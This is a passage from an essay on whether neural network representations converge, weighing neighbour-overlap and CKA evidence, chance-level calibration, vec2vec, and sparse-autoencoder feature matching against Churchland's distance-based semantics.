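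Their main evidence compares neighbours instead of distances. Take a set of n pictures with captions. For each picture, find the k pictures whose activation vectors are nearest to it in a vision model. For its caption, find the k nearest captions in a language model. If Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are these two sets of neighbours for item i, then

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|

This overlap grew as the models became more capable. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the trend was limited to this measure. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all the pairs. CKA subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors, makes a table for each model of the dot products between every pair, and takes the cosine similarity of the two tables.

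Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that both width and depth can make larger models appear more alike by chance. Wider layers raise the CKA of unrelated activations. For random activations that vary equally in all d dimensions, the chance level on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers with 1,000 dimensions each score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers to compare.

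To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs many times and recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. A real score counts only if it exceeds a threshold c set by the shuffled ones:

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (maximum score − c)

The correction changes an observed score of 0.6 to 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. The trend in neighbour overlap survived, but the distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which things they represent as near each other, but not in the distances between those things.

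This would be awkward for Churchland because his measure depends on distances. If one model places three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 2 and 100, the fourth item's neighbours are in the same order in both models, but the four items form very different shapes.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the correction proves. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such reversals to correcting the best score over all layers, because that score's chance level depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively use. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the language models, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that the question of whether models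 converge globally remains open.

The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a change of scale. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among a million are much more like it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so overlap on the larger set depends on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

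*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for global structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. Models increasingly shared these links. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The trees therefore mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours.

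In 2025 Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one model's text vectors into another model's space without paired examples of the same text in both. This is close to Churchland's procedure of matching points without labels. Vec2vec could not work if the two spaces had unrelated shapes, so at least some text models share more structure than sharing the same labels would require.

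Two networks can match perfectly in the distances between their representations and still respond to different properties. Suppose all the red objects in a test set are round and all the green ones are square. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape could then produce identical distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing systems by such distances, a common method in neuroscience, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Testing objects whose colour and shape vary independently would distinguish these two networks, but nobody can separate every pair of properties that occur together in photographs or text.

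### Holism of meaning and holism of mechanism

Churchland accepts that his theory is holistic about meaning, because each concept's content depends on its relations to all the others. This holism is independent of the claim that a network is an integrated system, although the two can sound alike.

A system can have holistic meanings even if its parts are completely separate. For example, a table might store the coordinates of each colour in its own row. Changing the row for blue changes red's distance from blue and therefore, on Churchland's theory, the content of *red*. But the row for red stays the same, and any process that reads only that row works as before.

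In the interactive activation model of reading, by contrast, the word units compete, so the mechanism is integrated, but the unit for *blue* represents that word whatever the other units do.

Laakso and Cottrell's measure can't settle whether a network is integrated, because it depends on the distances between activation vectors, and rotating all the vectors leaves those distances unchanged. One network could keep two features in separate units while another mixes them across both, and the two would match perfectly on this measure. The three trained versions of NETtalk, for example, had similar groupings but no matching units. To learn whether networks share parts, researchers have to compare candidate parts directly.

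### Features that recur

*Towards Monosemanticity* reported similar sparse-autoencoder features in two small transformers trained from different random weights. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extended the comparison to different language models. One way to pair features from models of different widths is to run both models on the same text and look for features active on the same tokens.

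The features that autoencoders find in two models can match poorly because the models have different features or because the autoencoders divided the same features differently. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features, so the match between models needs to be judged against the match between autoencoders trained on one model.

Finding a good match for a feature in a second network is some evidence that the feature is not an artefact of the first. It is weaker evidence that the feature isn't an artefact of the method, since researchers usually apply the same kind of autoencoder to both networks. Autoencoders find single-word features even in transformers with random weights, so these features would recur across models that had learned nothing. Comparing trained models with random ones would help to identify such features.

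Two models may also share features simply because their training data overlaps. Both may have a feature for Arabic script, for example, because both learned from web pages that contain it. The feature would be no less real, since each model could still use it, but this explanation would count against the stronger idea that any capable network must develop the same features. Testing that idea would require models trained on text or images with as little in common as possible.

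Features in two models can also respond to the same text but have different effects. Fodor and Lepore give a similar example about brains, in which a pattern of activity in a few neurons makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might do something else or nothing at all, because its effect depends on what else the neurons connect to. In language models, researchers can take features that respond to the same text, change them by comparable amounts, and compare the effects on the models' answers. If the effects also match across many contexts, the features are good candidates for parts with stable functions. If the effects depend on the rest of each model, the models could share contents and still be integrated systems.
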